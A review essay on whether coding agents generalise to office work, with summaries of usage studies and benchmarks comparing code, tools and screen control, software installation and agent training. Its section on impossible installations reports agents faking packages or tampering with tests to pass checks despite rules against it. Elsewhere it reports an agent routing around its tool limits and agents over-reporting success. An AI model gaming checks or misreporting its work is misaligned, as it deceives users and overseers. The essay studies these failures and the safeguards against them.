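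All the evidence here comes from OpenAI, which sells the product, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* on the day OpenAI published its summary. OpenAI employs the lead author, and two of the academics took part as paid contractors. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. These interests don't make the counts wrong, and the paper states openly that OpenAI is an unrepresentative workplace. But the underlying messages are private, so outsiders can't easily check how they were classified, and most of the argument depends on those classifications.

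### What people do with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also tries to measure whether the work succeeded. It covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript and assigned the session to one of nine kinds of work. Anthropic checked these labels against automatic records, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code.

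Over the seven months, the share of sessions that people spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. The combined share for writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%.

Each session received only one label, for its main purpose. When a user asks for a sales analysis and Claude Code writes a script, hits three errors and repairs them, the session counts as analysis. Debugging could therefore have become more common within other work even as it became the main purpose of a smaller share of sessions. Later models may also have left fewer bugs for users to report. Either explanation would reflect well on the agent, but they have different implications for (Transfer). If debugging now happens within analysis, a skill from software is helping with office work.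 If there are just fewer bugs to fix, the figures don't show whether that skill carries over.

The rise in writing is similarly ambiguous, because programmers also write documents. Some of the increase may come from managers, salespeople and lawyers, whose occupations grew fastest outside software, and some from engineers who had Claude Code draft their design notes.

Anthropic used a model to judge from each transcript whether the user had got what they wanted. It called a success "verified" if the transcript also contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit (a saved change to a project's code) or the user's explicit confirmation. People in software occupations reached verified success in about 30% of their sessions and everyone else in about 26%. In sessions that changed code, the figures were 34% and 29%. When partial successes were included and hard evidence was not required,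 they were 89% and 88%.

These low verified rates mean that most transcripts contained no hard evidence, not that Claude Code failed 70% of the time. Two of the three kinds of evidence are specific to programming, so an excellent memo could easily go unverified. A flawed session could also be recorded as a verified success, because the transcript doesn't show mistakes the user never noticed. If the user with the misfiled rent glanced at the spreadsheet and wrote "perfect, thanks", the model would probably judge that the session had succeeded, and the thanks could count as hard evidence.

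The comparison of occupations groups sessions by the user's occupation, whatever the task. In Anthropic's own example, a lawyer who builds a script to flag missing clauses in a folder of contracts counts under legal occupations, even though the session is mostly software work. The near-equal success across occupations in sessions that changed code is therefore evidence that people without a programming background can now direct programming. It doesn't show that Claude Code is nearly as good at other kinds of work. (Transfer) needs a comparison of success at programming with success at, say, bookkeeping, using an equally strict check for both.

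Expertise in the task mattered more than occupation. The model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, so an accountant who knew which reconciliation rules a script must enforce could rate as an expert without knowing any Python. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users of intermediate skill or above in 28–33%. Anthropic also examined sessions with signs of trouble, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Novices reached verified success in 4% of their troubled sessions, and experts in 15%. Novices failed and left without a line of code in 19% of theirs, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

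Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value, subject and month, which rules out some simpler explanations, but it can't rule out that the result comes from how expertise and success were measured. The model rated users as more expert partly for what they asked Claude to verify, and passing tests were one way for a success to count as verified. A user who types "now run the tests" may therefore raise both scores. The expertise rating also depended on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that goes badly could make a competent person look like a novice. Experts also got into trouble over harder problems, with roughly twice the estimated value, so the two groups were not recovering from the same problems.

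Even so, the result matters for claims that coding agents recover from errors, because users do some of the recovery in these records. In these sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Johnston and colleagues report that SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions by Baumann and colleagues, also contains many corrections by users. A personal agent that acts unprompted has no user present to correct it. Anthropic left out the sessions most like that case, in which Claude Code runs inside an automated process with nobody in the conversation.

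### Why the use of these products spread

Even if the figures are right and millions of people have taken up coding agents and their descendants for other work, that doesn't show that coding skill was the reason, because too much else changed at the same time.

In July 2026, for example, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, the new desktop app and a new model, GPT-5.6, on the same day. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that the user count rose from 6 million to 9 million in the following days. OpenAI suspended the five-hour usage limit on its paid plans at 6 million and gave users fresh allowances at each further million. The count now combined Codex with ChatGPT Work, and OpenAI didn't explain how recently someone must have used either to be "active", so the 9 million may include existing ChatGPT customers who tried the new mode once. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*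 (2026) puts the combined figure at over 35 million a week by late September. A better model, a more prominent button and a more generous allowance would all have raised the count, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

The earlier growth has the same problem. Johnston and colleagues mark several product changes on their chart of new users, including a desktop app with free access, a Windows version and an update for knowledge work. Each removed an obstacle for people who would not have used a command line.

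OpenAI's experience shows how much encouragement can increase use. In January 2026 its legal and recruiting departments hardly used Codex. By early April Codex accounted for about 20% of their tokens, and within another month about 75%. Over the same months the company ran training sessions on Codex and collected feedback, and its staff had no usage limits. Johnston and colleagues argue that adoption can't depend only on what models can do, because it clearly differs between places where the same model is available. By the same argument, it can't depend only on an agent's coding skill. A lawyer at OpenAI and a lawyer elsewhere could use much the same agent, trained on much the same software, but in June the average lawyer at OpenAI produced more than 85% of their tokens with Codex, compared with 1.9% for the average lawyer in an outside organisation.

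An agent also doesn't have to start as a coding tool to be used for many kinds of work. Johnston and colleagues describe research by Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) on an agent in Perplexity's web browser, which was general-purpose from the start. Its early users used it for shopping, travel, study, career and office tasks. People will apparently try any agent on whatever they have to do, so the variety of requests Codex receives is weak evidence that training on software prepared it to handle them.

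The "skills" in the table may be another source of some of the competence that office work needs. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells the agent how to do a particular job. The share of Codex users who used at least one in a week rose from 5.4% at the start of March to 26.6% in June. At OpenAI, half of the conversations about collaboration used one. Many skills come with the product, but others contain one team's conventions for writing reports or the rules it follows. An accountant could write "monthly payments to Sam are rent" in such a file, and the agent would then file the $900 correctly, using a fact that the accountant knew and that practice at debugging would not have taught it.

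There is also a mundane explanation for why office products grew out of coding tools. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each had a harness that could run for hours, manage a long prompt, ask for permission and continue after a failed command. Programmers had been finding faults in these harnesses for a year. Any company in that position would reuse its harness for office work rather than start again, whether its models had learned to do that work from training on code, on office tasks or on a broad mix of data.

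## Experiments on acting through code instead of fixed tools or the screen

Experiments that give agents the same tasks but change how they act are the most direct evidence on (Means), the claim that code and a shell are enough for much computer work. They can address a gap in the usage records, which don't show how often agents did their work by writing code or whether another way of acting would have worked as well.

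An agent can act in three main ways. It can call one of a fixed set of tools by writing the tool's name and inputs, usually in a format called JSON. It can write code, either a script or a shell command. Or it can use a screen, choosing where to click or what to type based on a screenshot or a text outline of the page.

### Two hundred invoices

Suppose a small business has 200 invoices in an online accounting service, 25 of them unpaid. The owner asks an agent to find every unpaid invoice and draft a reminder to the customer.

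With fixed tools, the agent might have one that lists the invoice numbers, one that fetches an invoice and one that saves a draft email. The model requests the list once, fetches 200 invoices and saves 25 drafts, which makes 226 requests. It can make several requests in one pass through the loop, but it still has to write out each one. It may skip an invoice or miscopy an amount from a prompt that now contains all 200 invoices.

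With code, the model makes four decisions. It fetches one invoice to see what the data looks like, runs a script that goes through all 200 and prints the unpaid ones, runs another that fills in a template and saves the drafts, and opens a few drafts to check them. The script handles every invoice the same way, so it won't lose track partway through, but a mistake in it can affect all of them. If the script looks for invoices marked "unpaid" and the service marks late ones "overdue", the agent will leave out the customers who most need a reminder, and no error message will appear.

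With a screen, the agent takes three actions to open the invoice page and apply the "unpaid" filter. For each customer it then opens the invoice, switches to the email program, starts a message, types the address, subject and text, saves the draft and goes back. That is eight actions per customer and 203 in all. The service's own filter probably treats overdue invoices correctly, but any click can land on the wrong row.

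| | Fixed tools | Code | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions for 200 invoices, 25 unpaid | 226 | 4 | 203 |
| Decisions for 2,000 invoices, 250 unpaid | 2,251 | 4 | 2,003 |
| A typical mistake | Skips one invoice | Leaves out every overdue invoice | Types one wrong address |

These counts depend heavily on what the service's developers have built. A tool that lists only unpaid invoices would cut the requests from 226 to 26, and a "remind everyone" button would reduce the work on the screen to a few clicks. An agent that writes code depends less on developers having anticipated the task. More steps generally mean more chances to fail, but this agent's four decisions are much larger, so they aren't necessarily safer than 226 small ones.

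### Code against fixed tools

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presented CodeAct, the design that later studies of this question usually start from. CodeAct uses the ordinary tool-use loop, but every action is Python code. The researchers compared this with JSON and plain-text actions on 17 models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2.

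The researchers began with tasks that need only one tool call, so code could not help by combining steps. For most models, code did about as well as text and JSON or better, but one late version of GPT-4 did better with JSON (82.7%) than with code (76.7%). The researchers then wrote 82 harder tasks, in areas such as finance and travel planning, that typically need several calls to several tools. On these, the same GPT-4 solved 74.4% with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It took an average of 5.5 turns with code, compared with 7.6 or 7.7 with the other formats. The contrast between the two sets of tasks suggests that code helped mainly by letting the model combine steps.

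The abstract reports a gain of "up to 20%", meaning 20 percentage points in a favourable case, not on average. A version of GPT-3.5 gained more, improving by 24 points over its next-best format. Code was best or tied for best with 12 of the 17 models. Claude Instant did 11 points better with JSON than with code, and most of the open-weight models solved so few tasks in any format that their results mean little.

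Models have improved a great deal since then. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models on 309 tasks from a standard tool-calling benchmark, and 11 did at least as well with code as with JSON. The average over all 14 was still slightly lower with code, 77.0% against 78.6%, because three OpenAI models lost between 20 and 27 points. These three wrote a backslash and the letter n where a script needs a line break, so Python rejected any script of more than one line. An agent in an ordinary tool-use loop would have seen the error and could have tried again, but the experiment stopped each run after one script. Patel and colleagues attribute the failures to older generations of models. That doesn't quite fit, because one of the three, GPT-5.4-mini, is newer than GPT-5, which didn't have this problem.

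They also tested requests for many independent calls at once, similar to the invoice task. Using JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 made every call when asked for up to 70, but always left some out when asked for 100. Using code, it made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 in either format, so this is a weakness of particular models, not of fixed tools in general. The tools in this study only returned their inputs, so a high score shows that the model made the right calls, not that it could have used the results to finish a job.

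*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) measured task completion in a simulated company with 42 tools for billing, customer records and other work. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, completed 85.7% of 119 tasks with fixed tools and 99.2% with code, using 84% fewer tokens with code. The completion rate of a weaker model, Nemotron-3-Nano, rose from 36.1% to 55.5%. A third model, Gemma-4-26B, rose from 86.6% to 89.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

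These gains depended on short notes describing what each tool returns. Without the notes, Qwen still completed 97.5% of the tasks with code, but Gemma fell to 66.4% and Nemotron to 16.0%, both well below their scores with fixed tools. A likely reason is that a model using fixed tools sees each invoice before it decides what to do, whereas a model writing a script has to name the payment status field in advance, and a weaker model may guess the name instead of checking it.

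In software work, the format seems to matter much less. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), Patel and colleagues report that replacing a coding agent's usual tools with a single tool for running code changed pass rates by under three points. A coding agent's usual tools already suit its work, so there was less for code to improve.

### Three ways of using business software

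Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, compared all three ways of acting on real business platforms. They used 729 tasks on ServiceNow (IT support), GitLab (software projects) and ERPNext (accounts and stock). Each model attempted the tasks once with ready-made tools, once through a browser, and once through a shell that let it send requests to the platform's API. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average cost per task.

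| Model | Fixed tools | Browser | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 31.9% ($0.03) | 34.8% ($0.21) | 54.5% ($0.06) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.4% ($0.01) | 25.0% ($0.20) | 46.1% ($0.04) |

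Fixed tools did badly partly because the ServiceNow set had nothing suitable for 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. On the 444 tasks that were possible in all three ways, the four strongest models completed 52–60% with fixed tools and 73–79% with the shell. Much of this remaining gap arose because the tools were too limited. For example, a tool for creating a record might let the agent fill in only a few of its fields. The tools were off-the-shelf and open-source, and a more complete set would have done better.

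In a further test, the researchers gave the two Claude models a single tool that could send any request to the platform's API, but no shell, files or way to run a script. Sonnet completed 73.5% of the tasks and Opus 79.2%, slightly more than with the shell and at well under half the cost. Most of the shell's advantage over fixed tools therefore came from unrestricted access to the API rather than from writing code. In Sonnet's ServiceNow runs, 97.3% of the shell agent's actions were commands that only sent a web request.

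The shell's results still support (Means), since it did about as well as a browser on these three platforms, but they don't show that an agent needs a shell. However, most of these tasks take only a handful of requests, and the Claude models averaged between 9 and 15 actions per task with the shell. For the 200 invoices, the single tool would again need a separate request for each invoice, whereas a script could handle them all in a loop, so the shell might well do better than the single tool on bulk work.

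### Code added to the screen

OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 tasks in desktop programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and the email program Thunderbird. In *CoAct-1*, Song, Dai and colleagues (2025) built an agent for these tasks in which a planning model gives each part of a task either to a model that writes scripts or to a model that operates the screen. Scripts alone solved 35.7% of the tasks and averaged 1.1 steps, the screen alone solved 50.7% and averaged 11.2, and the combination solved 60.8% and averaged 10.2. A step could be a click or an entire script, so the step counts are not directly comparable.

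Scripts did worst on everyday programs (Chrome, Thunderbird and the video player VLC), where they solved 16.2% of the tasks, compared with 58.8% for the screen operator. On office documents, scripts solved 40.9% and the screen operator 43.5%, but together they solved 64.8%, so they must often have succeeded at different tasks. The low score for scripts on everyday programs looks like evidence against a strong form of (Means), but the two methods also used different models. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the scripts, while the screen operator was a model that OpenAI had trained specially for using computers.

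Screen agents can also gain from fixed tools. *MCPWorld* (2025) reports success rates of 70.7% for the screen alone, 53.2% for fixed tools alone and 75.1% for both. The benefit may come from any direct access to a program, whether or not the agent writes code.

Adding code doesn't always help, however. In *OS-Helix* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a model that had been doing tasks through the screen scored about 34% on a revised version of OSWorld, and about 32% after it was given a code tool. The drop could be chance, but there was clearly no large gain. The researchers then trained another model on about 31,000 examples that mixed clicks with code, followed by reinforcement learning on live desktops. That model could already use both clicks and code before this training, which raised its score from roughly 46% to 66.4%. In early attempts at the reinforcement learning, the model used more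 and more code while its scores fell. The researchers blamed the length of the scripts, which gave them more weight in training than short clicks, and corrected this by weighting each action equally.

An agent apparently has to learn both how to write a script and when a script is better than clicking. Bechard and colleagues saw the same difficulty when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 both a shell and a browser. They told it to prefer the shell for handling data, but on ServiceNow it used the browser for 82% of its actions and completed 72.1% of the tasks, slightly fewer than with the shell alone. The stronger Opus 4.6 completed 83.0%, the best ServiceNow result of any agent they tested. Sonnet would have reached 89.1% if it had always chosen the right method for each task.

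### How much of the difference is the model?

In Song and colleagues' system, replacing the planning model, o4-mini, with the stronger o3 raised the score by 17 points, while letting the agent run scripts as well as use the screen raised it by 10. On business software, by contrast, swapping one of the four strongest models for another changed the shell agent's score by at most 6 points, while moving the same model from fixed tools to the shell raised it by 35 to 40.

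The choice between shell and browser mattered most for the weaker models. Qwen and Gemma's completion rates on the business tasks were about 20 percentage points higher with the shell, while the Claude and GPT models did almost equally well with either. This suggests that the screen is harder to use but that strong models have largely mastered it, at least on these tasks. If so, code's advantage over the screen may increasingly be its lower cost.

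*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) tested coding agents in a browser on 300 tasks across 20 websites modelled on services such as Gmail, Slack and Airbnb. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol each completed 62.3% of the tasks within 50 browser actions. The best result for a general-purpose web agent was 30.3%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Code and Codex used newer models, so their results can't be compared directly with that figure, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was also tested in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, where it completed 48.0%. The two Gemini setups handled sound and video differently, but that can't explain the gap, which was no smaller on tasks without either (26.2% against 47.5%).

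Something about the coding harness therefore seems to help with web tasks. The ability to write code may not be the cause, because the coding agents controlled the browser through ready-made tools for clicking and typing. The result supports (Means) less than it supports the claim that a harness built for coding suits other work. Kerboua and colleagues warn against crediting such differences to the model or the harness alone.

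### Programs for robots

In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) applied coding agents to robot planning. In task and motion planning, a robot has to decide which objects to move, in what order, and exactly how to move its arm. These decisions depend on each other, since the robot may be unable to reach one block until it has moved another.

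The researchers gave Claude Code and Codex a written description of each of 28 simulated environments. The agents could reset the simulator, try out actions and view images of the scene. They had Python with two standard mathematics packages, but they had no internet access or ready-made robot skills and could not see the simulator's code. Each agent had a budget of $20 in model usage to write a program that could control the robot. The researchers then froze the program and ran it, without a model, on 100 new arrangements of objects.

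Planners that specialists had already built for 16 of the environments succeeded 47% of the time. Codex's programs succeeded 95% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 56% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Code's succeeded 82% of the time with Opus 5. The agents developed these programs partly by experimenting. In one run, Claude Code worked out the geometry of the robot's arm by moving a cube and comparing its predicted and actual positions, which cut the error from 38.9 to 1.8 millimetres.

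They did worst where the robot had to sweep or pour many small objects. On one sweeping task, Opus never succeeded and Astra succeeded 3% of the time. On a three-dimensional scooping and pouring task, they succeeded 9% and 14% of the time. Some failures came from misunderstanding the goal. In a sorting task, Astra's programs used a rule for assigning cubes to bins that worked with four cubes but failed every time with twenty. When the agent could read the simulator's code, and so find out which bin each cube belonged in, its success on that task rose from 43% to 95%. The specialists' planner was still better in a few environments. In one, it solved 74% of the arrangements and Opus solved 38%, because Opus's programs often kept trying to pick up a nearby block that was hard to grasp when there was an easier one on another table.

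Merler and colleagues also had Opus 5 write programs without letting it run its own tests. It received the simulator's code, the same budget and a fixed form of feedback on each attempt, and its programs averaged 28% across all 28 environments. Claude Code, with the same model and simulator code, averaged 84%. Being able to run, check and revise its programs probably explains much of this difference, though the researchers had also turned off the model's extended reasoning when it couldn't run its own tests.

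These results show that writing code can solve problems well outside ordinary software. But the simulator gave the agent every object's exact position, allowed unlimited restarts and signalled when the agent had reached the goal. The same conditions make software easy to practise on, but a real kitchen or inbox lacks them.

### What code can't reach, and what a shell can damage

Some services have no API, or an incomplete one. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, which takes two clicks in a browser. Bechard and colleagues found that when the shell agent tried this, it sent a request to what looked like the right address and received a reply indicating success, but nothing changed because the feature relies on browser cookies. The agent failed all ten of these tasks. The researchers also describe a drag-and-drop editor for automated workflows that the public API doesn't cover,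 though their benchmark didn't include it.

Results are less clear for visual tasks. To get a number from a chart, the shell agent had to find the underlying data and recalculate the number, but the browser agent, which could see the chart, scored no better. Agents need suitable tools to handle sound and video, however they act. In *WebArena-Pro*, Claude Code solved 48.8% of the tasks that depended on a recording's content when it had tools for transcribing speech and extracting video frames, and 14.0% without them.

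A shell can also do more damage than a narrow set of tools. If the business owner gives the agent a login that can delete invoices, a script with a faulty condition could delete all 200, while a stray click would probably affect only one. A set of tools that can't delete anything is usually safer, but an agent may find a way around its limits. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, Bechard and colleagues' fixed-tool agent got around a missing tool by creating and running a script on the platform's server.

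The researchers argue that restricting which shell commands an agent may use is weak protection, because a single permitted command for sending web requests can reach the whole API. They favor restricting the login instead, so that the agent can read invoices and save drafts but can't delete invoices or send email. They also advise against letting agents read the login details they use, though their own agents could. Their audit found that unintended changes were rare, but they didn't test the agents against anyone trying to mislead them. The benchmark also checks only whether the requested change happened, not whether everything else stayed the same.

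## Experiments on installing software, debugging and recovering from errors

Commands often fail, even for agents that go on to finish the task, so an agent with a shell must be able to recover from errors. Recovery involves reading the error, working out its cause, choosing a repair, checking the repair and deciding when to stop. An agent can be good at some of these and bad at others.

### One failed installation

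FHEMPY is a Python extension for home automation. Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SetupX*, describe an attempt to install it by Repo2Run, an agent designed for setting up software. FHEMPY uses Poetry, a tool that installs packages in the exact versions that a project's developers recorded in a "lock file". The command `poetry install` failed because of a conflict between versions. An agent in this position has five things to do:

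1. It has to read the error. Poetry's output for such a conflict typically includes the words "version solving failed" and the names of the packages that clash.
2. It has to work out the cause, which here is that two requirements can't both be met. The cause is often less clear. `ModuleNotFoundError`, for instance, may mean that a Python package is missing or that a system library outside Python is.
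3. It has to choose a repair. Repo2Run repeated similar commands, then gave up on Poetry and used `pip install`, which ignores the lock file. This brought in versions that the developers hadn't chosen, and they caused further errors. It would have been better to read the lock file and settle the conflict within Poetry.
4. It has to check the repair. If `pip install` ends without an error, that shows only that the packages are on the disk. A better check starts the program and runs its tests.
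5. It has to decide when to stop, either because a good check has succeeded or because there is evidence that no repair is possible. In the second case it should tell the user.

A bad repair can be hard to undo, because removing a package doesn't always reverse everything that installing it changed. Zhou and colleagues' agent, SetupX, therefore saves a snapshot of the whole system before it tries a repair. If a problem appears several steps later, the agent can return to any earlier snapshot.

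### How often agents get unfamiliar software running

The Chinese company Xiaomi used an automated pipeline to set up the many working software projects it needed to train its model MiMo-V2-Flash. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) states that the pipeline succeeded 70% of the time across eight programming languages. That rate is good enough for a company that can discard the projects that don't install, but not for a person who needs one particular program.

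Zhou and colleagues compared systems on 100 Python projects. All the systems ran on the same model, Qwen3.5-Plus, so the differences come from the harnesses. SetupX succeeded on 92% of the projects, Claude Code on 73%, and the best of the older specialised tools on 59%. SetupX stores past errors and the repairs that fixed them, and without this store it succeeded on 82%. With a much more expensive model, Claude Opus 4.6, it still succeeded on 92%. These results may overstate SetupX's performance, because its designers also built the model-based judges that decided what counted as success.

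*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. Agents were given a fresh cloud machine, a research paper and the paper's code, and had to get the code running. The 51 tasks came from research published between 2008 and 2025. Many needed drivers for a graphics card, and five involved building a custom version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. After each attempt, a hidden verifier ran a small version of an experiment from the paper. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 51.0% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 47.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 27.5%, Grok 4.20 on 11.8% and GPT-5.4-Mini on 7.8%. Much stronger models have come out since, so the scores are probably out of date, but the failures are still informative.

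In 82 of the 181 failures, the verifier encountered an ordinary error, such as a crash, a missing package or code that wouldn't compile. In the other 99, the software passed these general checks but didn't produce what the experiment required. Nineteen tasks went unsolved by all five models, and these tended to combine several problems, such as an old library version and a missing driver.

The models also differed in how much of a repair they could complete. SILT, a data-storage system from 2011, no longer compiles because a library it uses has since dropped some features. GPT-5.4-Mini replaced old names with new ones where it could, got stuck, and accurately reported partial success. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file that recreated the missing features, changed eight other files, and got SILT running.

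### Checks that test the wrong thing

In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped on its own rather than running out of time or steps. It reported success in 60 of these cases and partial success in 32. GPT-5.3-Codex stopped too early 12 times, and in all 12 cases it had run a meaningful check first and reported success.

One of these tasks involved AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models. The agent installed AdaLoRA's library and tested it successfully on a toy model it had written. The verifier then ran the paper's own experiment, which failed because the `huggingface_hub` package was missing. The agent's test didn't need that package, so it couldn't reveal the problem. The spreadsheet agent that checked whether an average lay between the lowest and highest values made a similar mistake.

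Specialised setup tools have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues found that three of them reported success rates 23 to 52 percentage points higher than independent checks did. With one tool, 90% of the projects passed an automatic scan for missing packages, but only 38% passed when a checker tried to load the packages.

Researchers have asked since 2023 whether models can correct themselves without outside help. That year, Xinyun Chen and colleagues had models debug their own programs. Accuracy rose by up to 12 percentage points when the models could run unit tests, but by only 2 or 3 when they relied on their own explanations of the code. A few months later, Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review their answers to reasoning problems without telling them whether the answers were right. The models struggled to correct themselves, and some did worse after the review.

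Installation is an easier test because an agent can get outside feedback by running a command. But *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (2025) planted realistic errors in installation instructions and found that agents had some ability to recognise the errors but were poor at repairing them. The AdaLoRA case shows that an agent also has to know which feedback to ask for. I think not knowing this is the more serious problem for office work, where fewer mistakes produce an error message.

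Wang and colleagues also classified what agents did after a command failed. Successful attempts contained about 6 failed commands on average, and unsuccessful ones about 13. Agents responded by reading logs and files or changing the command after 53% of failures in successful attempts and 36% in unsuccessful ones, where they more often just waited or tried again. Hard tasks probably produce both more failures and more aimless retrying, so this doesn't prove that reading logs causes success. The difference also partly reflects how the researchers counted, because they treated commands that took too long as retries.

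### Installations that can't succeed

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a project report from Uppsala University, tested agents on software they could not legitimately install, where the right response was to give up. Each project needed a package the agents could not access, for example because it was on a company's private server. The agents could only make the project's tests pass by writing a fake package or tampering with the tests.

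Agents usually cheated. SetupX, running on Qwen3.5-Plus, cheated in all 16 runs where the prompt had no rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs after Matter added one. In one run with the rule, the agent referred to it twice, then wrote a fake package anyway and called it "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

Matter then built a simpler agent to find out what would prevent this. Without safeguards, both models tested, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, cheated in all 16 runs. A tool for reporting problems had no effect by itself, because neither model used it. Cheating fell to zero for both models when Matter combined a direct rule against fake packages, the reporting tool, and a harness that ended the run once the agent filed a report. The safeguards did not stop the agents from setting up a comparison project whose packages were available.

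Whether the agent cheated also depended on the harness. When Matter added the same safeguards to Repo2Run as another text command, the agent still cheated in every run. It stopped only after Matter changed the format of the tool requests and replaced a prompt that heavily emphasized passing tests. The samples are small, and these later experiments used only two kinds of missing package, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

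An agent working through the folder of bank statements could face the same choice. If September's PDF were missing, it could tell the user or fill in the month with invented figures. Rewarding the agent only for passing a check would favour inventing the figures if the check couldn't detect them. But Matter tested only software, and the experiments don't show whether the habit came from training on code.

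### Learning to inspect, act and verify

Developers often train a smaller "student" model to imitate the trajectories of a stronger "teacher". *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that the best agent doesn't make the best teacher.

Researchers built Terminal-Lego, a collection of tasks with automatic tests, from questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow. They ran four teacher models on these tasks in the same harness, then trained student models on about 8,100 successful trajectories from each teacher, using the same tasks for every teacher. They scored the teachers and students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of difficult shell tasks.

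| Teacher | Teacher's score | Actions that followed a relevant inspection | Score of the larger student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 2.5% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 7.3% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.5% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 13.4% | 20.6% |

The third column explains the students' scores much better than the second. It shows the share of a teacher's actions that came after the teacher had looked at the relevant file or folder, for example by printing a script before editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to solve a task in about four turns and did little visible checking. DeepSeek-V3.2 took about seven turns, and often looked at files first and confirmed the result of each change. A student can copy that routine, whereas Claude's short solutions may depend on knowledge the student lacks.

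The evidence suggests that training on examples of DeepSeek-V3.2 making and fixing mistakes did not help students. When the researchers kept only trajectories without error messages, DeepSeek-V3.2's student still scored 19.1%, compared with 10.5% for Claude's. Using the longest of several successful attempts at a task did not help either, although these attempts contained more errors.

In another test, the researchers left the inspections in the trajectories but stopped training the student to produce them. The student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. Some fall was likely anyway, because this removed about 40% of the turns the student was learning to imitate. In the most convincing test, the researchers kept the same teacher, Claude Opus 4.6, but told it to inspect the files thoroughly before changing anything. Its student's score rose by 4 points, to 19.5%, and Claude's own success rate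 on the Terminal-Lego tasks rose from 88.7% to 95.4%.

Claude Opus 4.6 had also written the Terminal-Lego tasks, so it may have needed to inspect them less than the other teachers did. This could exaggerate the differences between teachers, though it wouldn't explain why the instruction to inspect helped.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view of reinforcement learning. It suggests that a model mostly learns individual commands in earlier training, and that reinforcement learning then shapes its habits, such as verifying a result before finishing or dropping an approach that isn't working. In the paper's data, measures of these habits predicted success fairly well (0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while having individual skills hardly did (about 0.55). If this is right, it is encouraging for (Transfer),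 because looking before acting is as useful with invoices as with code. But the paper studied only tasks done in a terminal.

### Learning when to stop

Agents can also be trained to persist, and they can persist too much. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained four copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the same set of about 59,000 trajectories. They varied only the length at which they cut the trajectories off, from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Each copy then attempted every task in an earlier version of Terminal-Bench eight times.

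| Cut-off, in tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved at least 6 times out of 8 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Training time, in hours | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

The model trained on the shortest pieces of trajectories tended to give up early. In a task that required collecting data from a website, it never recovered after it encountered the bug. It either treated the odd behaviour as acceptable or corrected the final report instead of the faulty data underneath. One would expect this if teachers deal with failed first attempts in the later parts of a trajectory, which the model was not trained on.

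The longest training pieces helped most on tasks where an initial failure was unavoidable. One such task was to modernise the build process of an old Fortran program, where the build has to fail before anyone can repair it. The model trained on 4,000-token pieces succeeded in 2 of 8 attempts, and the one trained on 16,000-token pieces succeeded in 7.

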